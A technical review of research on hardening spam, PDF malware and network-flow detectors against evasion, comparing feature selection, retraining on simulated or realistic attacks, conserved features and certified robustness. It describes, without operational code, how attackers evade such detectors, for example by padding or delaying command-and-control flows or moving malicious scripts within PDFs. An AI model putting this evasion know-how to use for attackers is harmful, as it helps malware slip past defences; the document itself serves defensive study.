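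In the PDF experiment, where the attacker could only add keywords, the method mostly kept those that were more common in malicious files. If legitimate files contain a keyword 20 times and a malicious file contains it three times, the attacker can add 17 copies to match. But if legitimate files contain it twice and the malicious file five times, adding copies only makes the file more suspicious. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking directly for features that the attacker can only change in the suspicious direction, since this needs no simulated attacks and would be much faster. These features are closely related to conserved features, which an attack needs in order to work.

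Both filters were two-class detectors. A defender could also calculate S for a one-class detector, because it requires only a decision function and some sample attacks. G is harder to use because, with normal data alone, a detector that accepts everything would have the best accuracy. The defender would have to include known attacks in G, and Fogla had warned that features chosen to catch known attacks may not help against others. His low-variance features avoid that dependence, but they provide no estimate of how much work evasion would take.

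### Keeping the selected features secret

The attackers in these experiments knew which features the classifier used. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) describes a spam filter that makes this knowledge less useful by switching at random between two classifiers, each with its own random subset of the features. In a preliminary test, the filter classified 86.8% of the attack data correctly, compared with 66.1% for a single classifier.

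A 2024 method by Zhang, Li and Ren combines adversarial feature selection with a random choice of classifiers. As Meymani and Razavi-Far describe it, the method adds features one at a time, balancing accuracy and robustness, and saves the set after every step. It then trains a support vector machine on each saved set and uses a random group of these classifiers for each decision. Its designers report much less evasion on spam, malware and handwritten digits, even when the attacker knows the system.

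However, the saved feature sets overlap heavily. The feature chosen first belongs to all of them, the second to all but one, and so on. An attacker who concentrates on the features chosen earliest will affect almost every classifier, whichever ones the system picks. Most of the benefit may therefore come from combining many classifiers rather than from the attacker's uncertainty about them.

### Replacing one feature with another

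Counting changed words measures a spammer's effort well only if each change makes the message less useful. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, object that attackers can often replace a feature with an equivalent one. A spammer can write "cash" instead of "money", or swap two letters in "clearance". Someone hiding a malicious script can use a different system command to copy a file.

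The usual cost function adds up the changes,

c(x′, x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|,

where x is the attack the spammer would ideally send, x′ is the altered version and aᵢ is the importance of feature i. If every aᵢ is 1, replacing "money" with "cash" costs 2, because one word disappears and another appears. Li and Vorobeychik instead compare each feature with its possible substitutes,

c(x′, x) = Σᵢ minⱼ aᵢ |x′ⱼ − xᵢ|,

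where j runs over the members of feature i's substitution group that the attacker has changed. The same replacement now costs nothing, while deleting "money" without a substitute still costs 1.

Feature selection can make such replacements more effective because it tends to remove redundant features, and synonyms are often redundant. Suppose a filter knows five pairs of synonyms, every spam message contains one word from each pair, and the filter flags messages with at least three of the ten words. Replacing words with their synonyms doesn't help the spammer, who has to delete three words instead. If feature selection keeps only the more common word of each pair, a spammer who had been using those five words can evade the filter by replacing three of them with their synonyms, without changing the message's meaning.

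Li and Vorobeychik simulated attacks on four types of classifier, using two email collections and a set of internet advertisements. From the Enron emails, they took 3,000 possible features and trained classifiers on between 5 and 1,000 of them. Without attacks, the error was usually lowest at a certain number of features. Attacks tended to raise that number, and substitution could make the rise in error more dramatic. A designer who chooses the number of features using unmanipulated data will therefore tend to choose too few.

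Their simpler remedy replaces each group of equivalent features with a single feature, such as "contains money or cash". In the invented example, this gives five features, the same number as in the reduced filter, but the spammer must again delete three words. The remedy often did better on the Enron emails than two existing methods that model the attacker. It did relatively poorly on the other email collection, although an ordinary classifier already had a fairly low error there. Broad groups may be one reason, because they can merge innocent words with suspicious ones. The groups in some experiments allowed changes of up to two letters, which would put "cash" together with "case" and "wash".

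The more general remedy chooses the features and weights together. It treats the problem as a game in which the defender first publishes a linear classifier and each attacker then responds with the cheapest evasion. With w as the vector of feature weights, the defender minimises

α Σ ℓ(−w·x) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(w·F(x; w)) + μ Σᵢ |wᵢ|.

The first sum covers legitimate messages and the second covers malicious ones. F(x; w) is the version of x that the attacker sends after learning about w, and ℓ is a penalty for classifying a message wrongly, or correctly by only a small margin. α balances the two kinds of error. The last term pushes unhelpful weights to zero, which removes those features from the filter, and μ controls how strongly it does so.

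To keep the calculation manageable, Li and Vorobeychik grouped the malicious messages into 100 clusters and built the list of possible attacks gradually, adding the attacker's best responses to the latest classifier in each round. They tested attackers with a cost budget of 5 and five filter queries, and attackers with a budget of 20 and ten queries. The method had lower error than the alternatives in every case they evaluated. It also kept more features when the attacker could make more queries, which fits the earlier finding that a filter under attack needs more features.

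Five or ten queries is a small number, but *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) later assumed attackers who knew the classifier and still found a significant improvement. The method's main drawback is that it can handle only dozens of features. Retraining on simulated attacks worked almost as well and could handle thousands.

The objection about substitution applies to the cost function Zhang and colleagues used in their spam experiment, but not necessarily to adversarial feature selection in general. A defender could put the new cost function into S, and the algorithm would then avoid words that have easy substitutes outside the set. But the defender would need a list of the substitutes, and spammers are good at inventing new ones.

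### Features that are cheap to change

Attackers can change some features much more easily than others, and recent tests suggest that this matters more than the number of features or the type of classifier. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) compares a standard set of malware features, called EMBER, with a set hand-picked for robustness. Each detector faced eight attacks on 200 malware samples that it had correctly identified. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a sample the label of the most similar training examples, failed on every attacked sample when it used the EMBER features. With the hand-picked features, its robustness was 93.5%. The choice of features also had a large effect on ordinary detection performance, so choosing between the two sets requires considering both.

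Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) measured the effort of evasion more directly in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*. They trained four classifiers to recognise phishing websites from up to 30 features, each rated suspicious, neutral or legitimate. Changing a feature of the page's appearance or its security certificate by one level counted as 1 unit of effort, because an attacker could do it within about a day. Changing a feature such as domain age or traffic counted as 4 units per level, because it takes weeks. The simulated attackers could only make features look more legitimate. For each of 300 phishing sites that all four classifiers had caught, an exact search found the evasion that required the least effort.

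| Features used | Accuracy without attack | Median cost of evasion | Sites that could not evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 92.7–96.5% | 2 | 0% |
| 8, mostly slow to change | 86.9–90.4% | 2 | 0% |
| All 30, slow features cannot look fully legitimate | 92.7–96.5% | 2 | 0% |
| The same 8, slow features cannot look fully legitimate | 86.9–90.4% | 2 | 0% for logistic regression, 17–19% for the others |
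| 7, all quick to change | 86.2–87.1% | 1 | 0% |

The medians cover only the sites that could evade detection. The set of eight features was supposed to rely on ones that are hard to fake, but it included the security certificate. The easiest attack almost always began by changing the certificate, so removing 22 other features did not raise the median effort needed to evade.

Removing features helped only under the stricter assumption that attackers cannot make the slow features look fully legitimate. With the reduced feature set, three of the four classifiers stopped 17–19% of attacks, compared with none when they used all 30 features. Accuracy fell by between five and six percentage points. Allagan and colleagues fixed the classification threshold rather than the false positive rate, so part of the improvement in attacks stopped may come from flagging more sites overall, including legitimate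 ones.

Allagan and colleagues also present a proposition that no classifier can raise the minimum evasion cost without changing the features or their costs. It assumes that every classifier already lets a certain share of sites through after one change of the cheapest kind, so it doesn't rule out a classifier that lets fewer through. The experiments are better evidence, since four quite different classifiers had the same median evasion cost.

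They also recalculated the costs assuming the certificate was harder to fake. The median cost for the eight-feature set rose from 2 to 3. With all 30 features it stayed at 2, because the attackers changed other easy-to-change features instead.

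## PDF malware detectors: retraining on simulated and on real attacks

Retraining can generate its training examples with the same kind of simulated attacker used for feature selection, one that changes feature values directly. These examples are quick to compute. Experiments on malicious PDF files tested whether a detector trained on them also resists an attacker who has to produce a working file.

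### Why researchers chose PDF files

A PDF file consists of objects, such as pages, images and scripts, that refer to one another. Keeping only the shortest chain of references from the root object to each other object reduces this structure to a tree. Software can automatically add, remove or swap parts of the tree, then open the altered file in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the file does. If the sandbox still records malicious behaviour, the altered file is a realizable attack. Spam can't be checked this way because only a human reader can judge whether an edited message would still persuade anyone.

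Xu, Qi and Evans built this check into an automated attack, EvadeML, in 2016. EvadeML can insert, delete and swap objects, and it uses the detector's scores to select which altered files to modify further. Researchers also had Contagio, a public collection of malicious and harmless files, and several published detectors that were about 99% accurate. All the PDF detectors discussed here are two-class.

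### The retraining procedure

The procedure comes from Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*. It works with any learning algorithm and any simulated attack:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. Run the attack against this classifier, starting from each malicious training example.
3. Add every altered example that is not yet in the training data, labelled as malicious.
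4. Train the classifier again on all the data, including the attacks added in earlier rounds.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack produces nothing new.

At the stopping point, the training data already contain the attack's best answer to the final classifier for every malicious example. Let R be the classifier's total penalty for errors on the enlarged training data, and let A be its total penalty if attackers replaced every malicious example with that best answer. R counts all the same altered examples and some others, and penalties are never negative, so

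A ≤ R.

A classifier that fits its enlarged training data well therefore also resists this attack on these examples. Li and colleagues state the result slightly differently, as an upper bound on the lowest A that any classifier of the same type could achieve.

The procedure can stop while evasion is still possible. Suppose an altered malicious file has exactly the same feature values as a common kind of normal file. The classifier must give both the same label, so it may go on accepting both. In the next round the attack finds the same file again, nothing new enters the training data, and the procedure stops. R is then large, and the bound, though correct, is useless.

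The guarantee also covers only the training examples and the attack used in step 2. It fails if a real attacker searches better than the simulated one, or if the defender later removes some of the added attacks to rebalance the classes. It assumes that the attack always produces the same result against the same classifier, which a randomised attack like EvadeML does not. If features can take infinitely many values, the attack may never run out of new examples. In Li and colleagues' experiments on spam and handwritten digits, the procedure stopped after 5 to 20 rounds.

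A simulated attacker can also be stronger than a real one. Li and colleagues used data from an experiment in which people tried to get emails past a spam filter, and the people were considerably less successful than the automated attack.

### Feature-space attacks against working files

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, used this procedure to compare two ways of hardening the same detectors. One retrained them on working files produced by EvadeML, and the other on feature-space attacks. The feature-space attacker chose x′ to

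minimise f(x′) + λc(x′, x),

where f is the detector's score, positive for files it considers malicious, and c is the squared distance between the original features x and the altered ones. For yes-or-no features, c is simply the number of features changed. With λ = 0.005, the attacker is willing to change a hundred features if this lowers the score by more than 0.5. With λ = 0.05, the same changes would have to lower it by more than 5. This attacker does not stop at the border but keeps going as long as the score falls fast enough.

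Two of the detectors, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, use a file's structure. Each of their features records whether a certain path exists in the file's structural tree. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses a file's content and metadata, such as its size and how often certain keywords occur. One version keeps these values as numbers, and the other records only whether each value is zero. All four detectors are support vector machines with curved decision boundaries.

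Tong and colleagues trained the detectors on about 10,000 files, then tested each one adaptively with new EvadeML attacks based on 100 malicious files kept out of training. The table gives the evasion rates. The fifth column covers a refinement of the feature-space attacker, explained below.

| Detector | Features | Original | Retrained on feature-space attacks | The same, with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
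|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 | 84% | 38% | 13% | 4% |
| Hidost | 961 | 98% | 30% | 0% | 2% |
| PDFRate, numbers | 135 | 98% | 0% | not applicable | 4% |
| PDFRate, yes or no | 135 | 0% | 0% | 0% | not needed |

Retraining the structural detectors on feature-space attacks, the more convenient attacker model, was clearly not enough. They still missed about a third of the files, but caught nearly all of them when retrained on EvadeML. For the version of PDFRate with numeric features, feature-space retraining worked at least as well as retraining on EvadeML. The results differed by four files in a hundred, which could be chance.

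Retraining SL2013 on EvadeML needed only 40 malicious files but took ten rounds. EvadeML did not begin to fail noticeably until after the sixth, so a defender who stopped after two or three would have gained little.

The yes-or-no version of PDFRate resisted EvadeML without retraining. In the feature-selection experiments, attackers could imitate normal files by adding more copies of a keyword, but extra copies don't affect a detector that records only whether the keyword is present. This may explain part of the result, although the result surprised Tong and colleagues.

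These evasion rates were not measured at the same false positive rate, but Tong and colleagues also show how well each detector separated undisguised malicious files from normal ones. Retraining on EvadeML barely changed this separation. Feature-space retraining made Hidost miss significantly more malicious files at false positive rates below 1%, and PDFRate with numbers had a similar problem below 1.5%. The loss in detection is therefore larger than it appears from AUROC values of around 0.99.

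### Conserved features

A feature-space attacker can "evade" a detector by deleting the malicious script. Retraining then adds the description of a harmless file to the malicious class. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, measured how often this happens. They ran a feature-space attack against 13 neural networks, with no limit on the number of changes, and on average more than 99% of the altered feature lists evaded detection. They then turned the lists for 495 malicious files back into PDF files. About 65% of these evaded detection, but fewer than 6% both evaded detection and remained malicious.

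Tong and colleagues therefore forbade the simulated attacker to change conserved features, which they define as features that an attacker cannot change on their own without breaking the attack. They found them with the sandbox:

1. Delete each object of a malicious file in turn and run what remains. If the file is still malicious, the corresponding feature is not conserved.
2. Replace each remaining candidate with an object from a harmless file and run the result. If the file is still malicious, the feature is not conserved either.
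3. Combine the results for many files. Drop a feature, along with any that depend on it, if the files that can do without it outnumber those that need it by at least three to one.

Under the last rule, a feature that ten files need stays on the list even if 25 others can do without it. The lists had eight features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for the yes-or-no version of PDFRate. They include script objects and the objects that trigger them, but also some objects that occur in almost every PDF file, such as the one that holds the pages. Ordinary feature selection would not find them. When Tong and colleagues trained a linear version of SL2013 with a penalty that left eight features, only three of those were conserved. The selection did not include all the conserved features until they let it grow to 510.

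The new attacker model adds one constraint to the old one,

x′ⱼ = xⱼ for every conserved feature j.

With this constraint, feature-space retraining reduced evasion of SL2013 from 38% to 13%, and evasion of Hidost from 30% to zero. The detectors also recognised undisguised attacks better than they did after retraining without the constraint. This fits the explanation that the unconstrained attacker had filled the malicious class with descriptions of harmless files.

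The result depends on which features the defender fixes. Tong and colleagues also tried fixing only the features that involve scripts, which an expert might choose without running any tests. Evasion of SL2013 then fell to zero, better than with the full list, but evasion of Hidost was 47%, worse than with no fixed features. The listed features also have to be binary, because Tong and colleagues leave open how to define a conserved feature that takes many values.

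A version of SL2013 that used only the eight conserved features stopped every EvadeML attack. But with a threshold that wrongly flagged 4% of normal files, it missed 11% of undisguised malicious ones. An attacker must keep the conserved features, but normal files may contain them too.

### Attacks that the defender did not train against

The last column of the table shows retraining at its best, because the detectors were retrained and tested with the same attack, EvadeML. Tong and colleagues also tested them with five other attacks. Some add content to make a malicious file resemble a normal one, one hides malicious content in a normal file, and one exploits an error in how the PDFRate reimplementation reads files.

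The detectors retrained on EvadeML did badly against other attacks. In most cases, MalGAN, an attack that uses a neural network to choose which features to add, evaded them every time. Detectors retrained on feature-space attacks with conserved features stopped all of the MalGAN attacks. An improved imitation attack usually evaded the EvadeML-retrained version of PDFRate that uses numeric features, but the version retrained in feature space remained robust. The version of PDFRate that uses binary features, which EvadeML had never evaded, was also vulnerable to the imitation attack until it was retrained in feature space.

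The attack that exploited the reading error was designed to defeat conserved features, and it always evaded a detector that used only those features. The detector retrained with those features held fixed still caught 98% of the attacks because it also used other features.

A realistic attack is therefore not necessarily the better one to train against. EvadeML produces working files, but it explores only the changes its search favours, and here it started from just 40 files. The feature-space attacker can change any feature that is not fixed, so it covers methods nobody has programmed yet. However, hiding malicious content in a normal file still defeated some of the structural detectors' defences by putting scripts at paths that those detectors do not record, and retraining cannot teach a detector to use information it never receives. Tong and colleagues did not turn MalGAN's output into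 files. They counted it as realizable because it only adds features, which an attacker can usually do by adding objects.

### Guarantees for bounded changes

Retraining covers only the altered files that an attack happens to find. Chen and colleagues instead trained neural networks to resist every possible change within a stated limit. They measure a change by counting the branches directly under the root of the PDF's tree structure that differ between the original and altered files. Their features cover 42 such branches. All pages belong to the same branch, so adding one page or a thousand counts as a change to one branch, even though it can alter as many as 1,195 of the 3,514 features.

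To check a file, the method calculates the lowest score that any permitted change could give it. Suppose the score is 5a − 2b − 2c, the detector flags positive scores, and a file contains a but not b or c. If the attacker may insert b and c, the lowest possible score is 1, so the detector is certain to catch the file. If b and c had weights of −3, the lowest score would be −1 and the file would fail the check. For a network with several layers, the method can only calculate a range of scores somewhat wider than the true one. The detector will still catch any file that passes the check, whatever permitted changes the attacker makes, but a file that fails may or may not be able to evade detection.

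During training, Chen and colleagues add this worst case to the ordinary penalty,

L(x) + max L(x̃) over all x̃ within the limit,

so the network learns to fit the original files and to keep the worst case low. They trained several networks this way. One has a narrow guarantee, against either insertion or deletion within a single branch. Another has a broader one that also covers insertion anywhere. The table shows the share of malicious test files that passed each check.

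| Detector | False positive rate | Deletion in one branch | Insertion in one branch | Deletion in two branches | Insertion anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.3% | 0% | 49.8% | 0% |
| Adversarially retrained network | 0.15% | 98.5% | 0% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Narrow guarantee | 0.56% | 99.7% | 91.9% | 85.3% | 0% |
| Broad guarantee | 1.89% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 89.0% |
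| Monotonic classifier | 1.78% | 7.7% | 99.0% | 0% | 99.0% |

The monotonic classifier follows a proposal by Incer and colleagues. Adding features can never lower its score, so it resists insertion but has almost no protection against deletion. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* proves that such models are robust if attackers can only change features in the suspicious direction. It also proves the converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one on some set of features. Those features are hard to find for PDFs because attackers can delete objects as well as add them.

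A value of 0% in the table means that no file is guaranteed to be detected, not that every file can evade detection. The adversarially retrained network scores 0% against insertion in one branch, but when Chen and colleagues attacked it within that limit, it still detected 84.6% of the files. The true share of files that cannot evade it this way is therefore between 0% and 84.6%. When the same attack could insert features anywhere, the network detected 94.7% of the files, even though every insertion that had worked in one branch was still allowed. The attack was evidently weak, so these results are little evidence that the network is robust.

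The limits also keep false alarms down. Chen and colleagues report that an earlier attempt at adversarial training on the same PDF collection raised the false positive rate to as much as 85%. This can happen when simulated attacks look too much like normal files. Even with limits, the narrow guarantee increased false alarms from about 2 to about 15 among 2,698 normal files.

### What larger changes did

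An attacker has no reason to change only as many branches as the guarantee covers. Chen and colleagues ran an improved version of EvadeML that could change any number of branches, and it eventually got all of its malicious files past the network with the narrow guarantee. Evading that network took up to 43 edits per file and 475 changed features, compared with at most two edits per file and 133 changed features for the ordinary network.

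The difference is less impressive when measured in time. EvadeML needed between three days and two weeks on a desktop computer to get nearly 500 files past each of the four detectors it defeated completely. That is roughly 9 to 41 minutes per file, a small obstacle for an attacker who needs only one file to get through.

Chen and colleagues also designed attacks for specific defences. The attack on the narrow guarantee spread its changes over more branches, and the median number of edits fell from 11 to 8. The attack on the monotonic classifier moved the malicious script to another place in the same file. A single move was enough for 70% of the files, and all the files evaded detection with no more than ten changed features. Combining both methods got 56% of files past the network with the broad guarantee after three weeks, when the search stopped making progress.

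The last two detectors can be compared fairly because their false positive rates were almost the same, 1.78% and 1.89%, and the one with the broad guarantee did much better. The narrow guarantee is harder to judge because the ordinary network flagged fewer normal files. Neither guarantee covers an attacker who starts from a normal file and inserts malicious content. The network with the narrow guarantee missed all 250 such files, and the one with the broad guarantee missed about half.

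Robustness may not require this increase in false alarms. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (2025) describes a detector that combines a file's reference structure with a language model's representation of its objects. It reports that earlier PDF classifiers with comparable robustness had a false positive rate 71 times higher. However, its most robust version was 99.93% accurate on the standard data and 96.62% accurate on an extended set, so the results on Contagio may make PDF detection look easier than it is.

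### The same comparison outside PDF files

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for text, botnet traffic and Windows malware. For text, the unrealistic attack misspelt words and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. A spelling checker filtered out 87% of the successful misspellings, but only 7% of the synonym attacks. For botnets and malware, the unrealistic attack changed feature values without ensuring that the result was possible. The realistic botnet attack kept related traffic features consistent, and the realistic malware attack altered actual programs and ran them in a sandbox.

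The table shows how many items the detectors classified correctly under the realistic attack.

| Task | No hardening | Hardened with the cheap attack | Hardened with the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

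Retraining on unrealistic attacks worked as well as retraining on realistic ones for botnets, gave partial protection for text and did not help for malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues quadrupled the number of unrealistic examples for text and malware and found no further improvement. They conclude that adding more unrealistic examples will not help if a small number does not.

Realism does not explain these differences. The botnet examples that took little compute to generate gave full protection, although none of them satisfied the basic arithmetic constraints of network traffic. In the malware experiment, Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried a feature-space attack whose examples all satisfied the known constraints, but these examples gave no protection.

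They suggest looking instead at where the two attacks move an example. They measured how similar the directions are, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The values were about 0.9 for text and for Neris, but only 0.39 for malware. For botnets, both attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port. They also compared how far each attack moves an example, relative to its distance from the nearest example of the class it imitates. For malware, the unrealistic attacks covered 0.01 to 0.02 of the distance to the nearest normal program, while the realistic one covered 42 times the full distance.

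How far an attack moves examples seems to matter less than the direction it moves them in. On Neris, the unrealistic attack moved examples only about a quarter as far as the realistic one, yet retraining on them protected the detector completely. The malware result may also reflect the weakness of the attacks used more than a limit of feature-space attacks in general. Those attacks made tiny changes, and Dyrmishi and colleagues added them to the training data in a single round. Tong and colleagues' attacker moved further into the normal region and attacked again after every round of retraining. Retraining against it at least halved evasion of the structural PDF detectors.

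Recent work on malware has mostly favoured realistic attacks. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues for generating altered programs directly instead of changing their features. *REPLICANT* (2026) also modifies actual programs, and describes adversarial training as one of the few defences that have consistently held up in experiments. For text, *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) calls feature-space attacks "only very crude proxies" for rewording, and compares them with paraphrases written by a language model. A detector trained on one realistic attack can still be defenceless against another, as Tong and colleagues found with EvadeML.

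### When a cheap attacker model is enough

Less realistic attacks save enough time to be worth trying. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware experiment, a realistic example took 45 seconds to generate and a less realistic one took 0.002 seconds. Generating 1,500 examples would take about 19 hours with the realistic method and three seconds with the other, and iterative retraining repeats this work in every round.

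A defender can find out fairly quickly whether simulated attacks are good enough for retraining, because a few dozen working attacks are enough for a comparison. If both kinds change the same features in the same direction, as they did for botnets, retraining on the simulated attacks will probably also protect against real ones. If the simulated attacks mostly delete what makes the file harmful, the defender can look for conserved features and forbid the simulated attacker to change them. For PDF files, this took a sandbox and some automated tests, and retraining with the previously poor attacker model then protected against more attacks than retraining with EvadeML did.

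If real attacks change features that the simulated attacker leaves alone, generating more examples from that attacker does not help. The defender then needs a different simulated attacker or realistic examples, which take more work to produce and should preferably come from more than one kind of attack. Either way, the finished detector still has to be tested against new real attacks, because high robustness in feature space did not guarantee robustness to real attacks for SL2013 or Hidost.

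## Network-flow detectors: does retraining carry over to other attacks?

PDF detectors that resisted one attack after retraining sometimes had no defence against another. Researchers can study this problem more closely in network traffic because they can define each attack by the features it changes, then test every hardened detector against every attack.

### What a flow record contains

PAYL, McPAD and Anagram inspect the contents of packets, which reveal little when the traffic is encrypted. A flow detector instead uses a summary of each flow, which is the series of packets that two machines exchange over one connection. The summary typically includes the duration, the number of packets and bytes in each direction, and various timings.

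An attacker who controls an infected machine can increase most of these figures. Waiting before closing the connection makes the flow last longer, and sending junk data adds bytes and packets. Decreasing them is harder because the malware still has to do its work. Changing one figure can also change others, whether or not this helps the attacker. For example, making a flow last longer lowers its bytes per second.

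The attacker's control also depends on who owns the machine at the other end. Someone attacking a company's web server cannot decide how the server replies. But much malware reports to a command-and-control server that the attacker runs, so the attacker can add data in both directions. *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic* (Novo, 2020) proposes doing this with proxies, which are programs at either end that hold back the packets closing the connection or insert extra packets. The attacker does not have to rewrite the malware itself.

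### Evading a detector of encrypted malware traffic

Novo took 7,672 encrypted command-and-control flows from a public collection of malware traffic, added the same number of normal flows, and trained a neural network on 86 features. The detector missed 2.7% of the malicious flows and wrongly flagged 7.3% of the normal ones, which would be far too many on a real network.

The main attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It calculates whether raising or lowering each feature would increase the detector's error, then moves every permitted feature by the same amount in that direction. Novo scaled each feature to between 0 and 1 by dividing it by its largest value in the training data and taking the square root. The attack used a step of 0.3 on this scale, which is a large change. A flow that lasts 1% of the maximum duration has a scaled value of 0.1. Adding 0.3 gives 0.4, or 16% of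 the maximum, so the flow becomes 16 times as long.

When the attack could change all the features in either direction, 95.0% of malicious flows evaded detection, but no real attacker could do this. When it could only increase the duration, 35.5% evaded detection. Novo then made the same change in recorded traffic by delaying the last four packets of each flow, and evasion fell to 26.1%, probably because the delay altered other features too. A simpler attack, which multiplied the duration by 100 without using the detector's gradient, got 91.9% of the flows past the detector.

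That last result might not carry over to a one-class detector. After the multiplication, almost every flow had the maximum duration on Novo's scale, and a one-class detector would tend to flag such flows if normal ones rarely last that long. Most of the other flow detectors discussed here are also two-class, so the effects of retraining them may not carry over either. The analysis of what an attacker can change applies to both kinds, and both need to be tested after hardening against changes the defender did not simulate.

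### Testing each hardened detector against each attack

Novo generated altered flows with 13 versions of the attack, trained a separate hardened detector on each set, and tested every detector against all 13 attacks. The table shows the evasion rates for six of the attacks. "Volume" means the duration and the total numbers of packets and bytes. "Core" covers 27 features, which also include counts of acknowledgements and retransmissions. Except for the attack on all features, these attacks could only increase values.

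| Detector hardened with | All features | Duration | Duration × 100 | Volume | Core | Core, server side only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.1% | 36.1% | 97.6% | 35.0% | 54.4% | 91.1% |
| Duration | 95.2% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 11.6% | 70.1% | 91.1% |
| Duration × 100 | 95.8% | 5.9% | 0.2% | 29.9% | 80.1% | 91.5% |
| Volume | 94.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 69.0% | 96.9% |
| Core | 87.2% | 28.5% | 97.4% | 16.1% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
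| Core, server side only | 96.3% | 22.5% | 69.1% | 32.3% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| No hardening | 95.0% | 35.5% | 91.9% | 58.9% | 83.7% | 86.1% |

No hardened detector missed more than 1.6% of the flows when tested on the same attack used in its training, but evasion reached 97.6% when the attacks differed.

Some protection carries over to other attacks. Hardening with volume changes also stopped nearly all the attacks on duration, which is one of the volume features. This fits Dyrmishi and colleagues' botnet result, where training on unrealistic attacks protected against realistic ones that relied mainly on the same feature.

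But including a feature in the simulated attack isn't enough to harden a detector against changes to that feature. The attack on all features also changed duration, yet the detector hardened with that attack missed 36.1% of the flows with altered durations, about as many as the original detector. When dozens of features change at once, a detector can recognise the altered flows by any of them without learning anything about duration. Novo gives a similar explanation for the core features, where the effect of duration may be diluted among many others.

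An invented detector with two features shows how this can happen. On a scale from 0 to 1, normal flows have durations between 0.3 and 0.6 and byte counts between 0.1 and 0.3. Malicious flows have a duration of 0.1 and a byte count of 0.2, so a detector that flags durations below 0.25 catches them all. An attack that adds 0.3 to both features produces flows with a duration of 0.4 and a byte count of 0.5, which pass. After retraining on these flows, the detector also flags byte counts above 0.4, which stops this attack. But an attacker who adds 0.3 to the duration alone produces flows with a duration of 0.4 and a byte count of 0.2, which still pass because both values are well inside their normal ranges.

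Hardening sometimes made a detector worse. The original detector missed 86.1% of flows with core features altered on the server side, while the detector hardened with volume changes missed 96.9%. Novo did not carry out this attack with actual packets, and a proxy might not be able to produce the required combination of counts. If it can, the attack would be convenient because it needs a proxy only on the attacker's own server.

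The hardened detectors also did slightly worse on unaltered traffic. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was 92.7% for the original detector and at least 86% for every hardened version. With equal numbers of malicious and normal flows, a precision of 86% means a false positive rate of about 15%, twice the original rate.

### Attacking the retrained detector again

None of the attacks that produced the altered flows in that table targeted the hardened detectors, so even the diagonal is a static evaluation. Novo also ran several rounds of attack and retraining, using the attack on all features and three ways of choosing the malicious training data. The next table gives the evasion rate of each new attack against the detector it targeted.

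| Malicious flows in the training data | Original detector | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest altered flows only | 95.0% | 93.1% | 100.0% | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| Original flows and latest altered flows | 95.0% | 90.2% | 59.7% | 8.9% | 32.9% |
| Original flows and all earlier altered flows | 95.0% | 99.5% | 14.3% | 0.5% | 3.0% |

After one round of retraining, the detectors missed at most 0.2% of the old altered flows, but new attacks evaded them at least 90% of the time.

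Retraining worked best when it kept all the earlier altered flows, as in Li and colleagues' procedure. From the second round on, detectors trained only on the latest altered flows missed at least 99.8% of the original malicious flows, because their training data no longer contained any.

The low evasion rates in the last row are encouraging, but FGSM takes only a single step. Retraining can make that step ineffective while other changes still evade the detector. Novo tested these detectors only with the attack on all features, which no real attacker could carry out. One round of hardening against that attack had given no protection against altered durations, and the experiment does not show whether four rounds would.

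### Three defences for random forests

In *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2019) compared retraining with two other ways to harden a flow detector. They used traffic from six families of botnet malware, which puts infected machines under an attacker's remote control, and trained a separate random forest for each family.

Apruzzese and colleagues simulated an attacker who doesn't know the detector and adds fixed amounts to one or more of four features: duration, outgoing bytes, incoming bytes and total packets. The additions ranged from one unit per feature to 120 seconds, 1,024 bytes in each direction and 100 packets. A real bot could easily make such changes by waiting or sending junk. The researchers also recalculated the features that depend on these four, such as bytes per second. The 15 combinations of features,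 nine sizes of addition and six families produced 810 sets of altered flows.

For retraining, they added 10% of the altered flows to the training data. For feature removal, they left out the four features that the attacker changes. Their own proposal was a form of distillation, which trains a second model on the outputs of a first:

1. Train a random forest on the usual labels, 0 for normal and 1 for malicious.
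2. For each flow, calculate the share of trees that classify it as malicious. If 69 of 100 trees do so, the share is 0.69.
3. Train a second forest to predict these shares instead of the original labels.
4. Use the second forest as the detector, and flag a flow if the prediction rounds to 1.

Small changes to a flow should have less effect when the detector has learnt degrees of suspicion rather than a strict division into two classes.

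| Detector | Unaltered malicious flows detected | Altered flows detected | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forests | 96.8% | 25.7% | 2.3% |
| Retrained on 10% of altered flows | 97.0% | 49.9% | not reported |
| Four features removed | 89.7% | not tested | 15.0% |
| Distilled | 97.5% | 51.5% | 2.0% |

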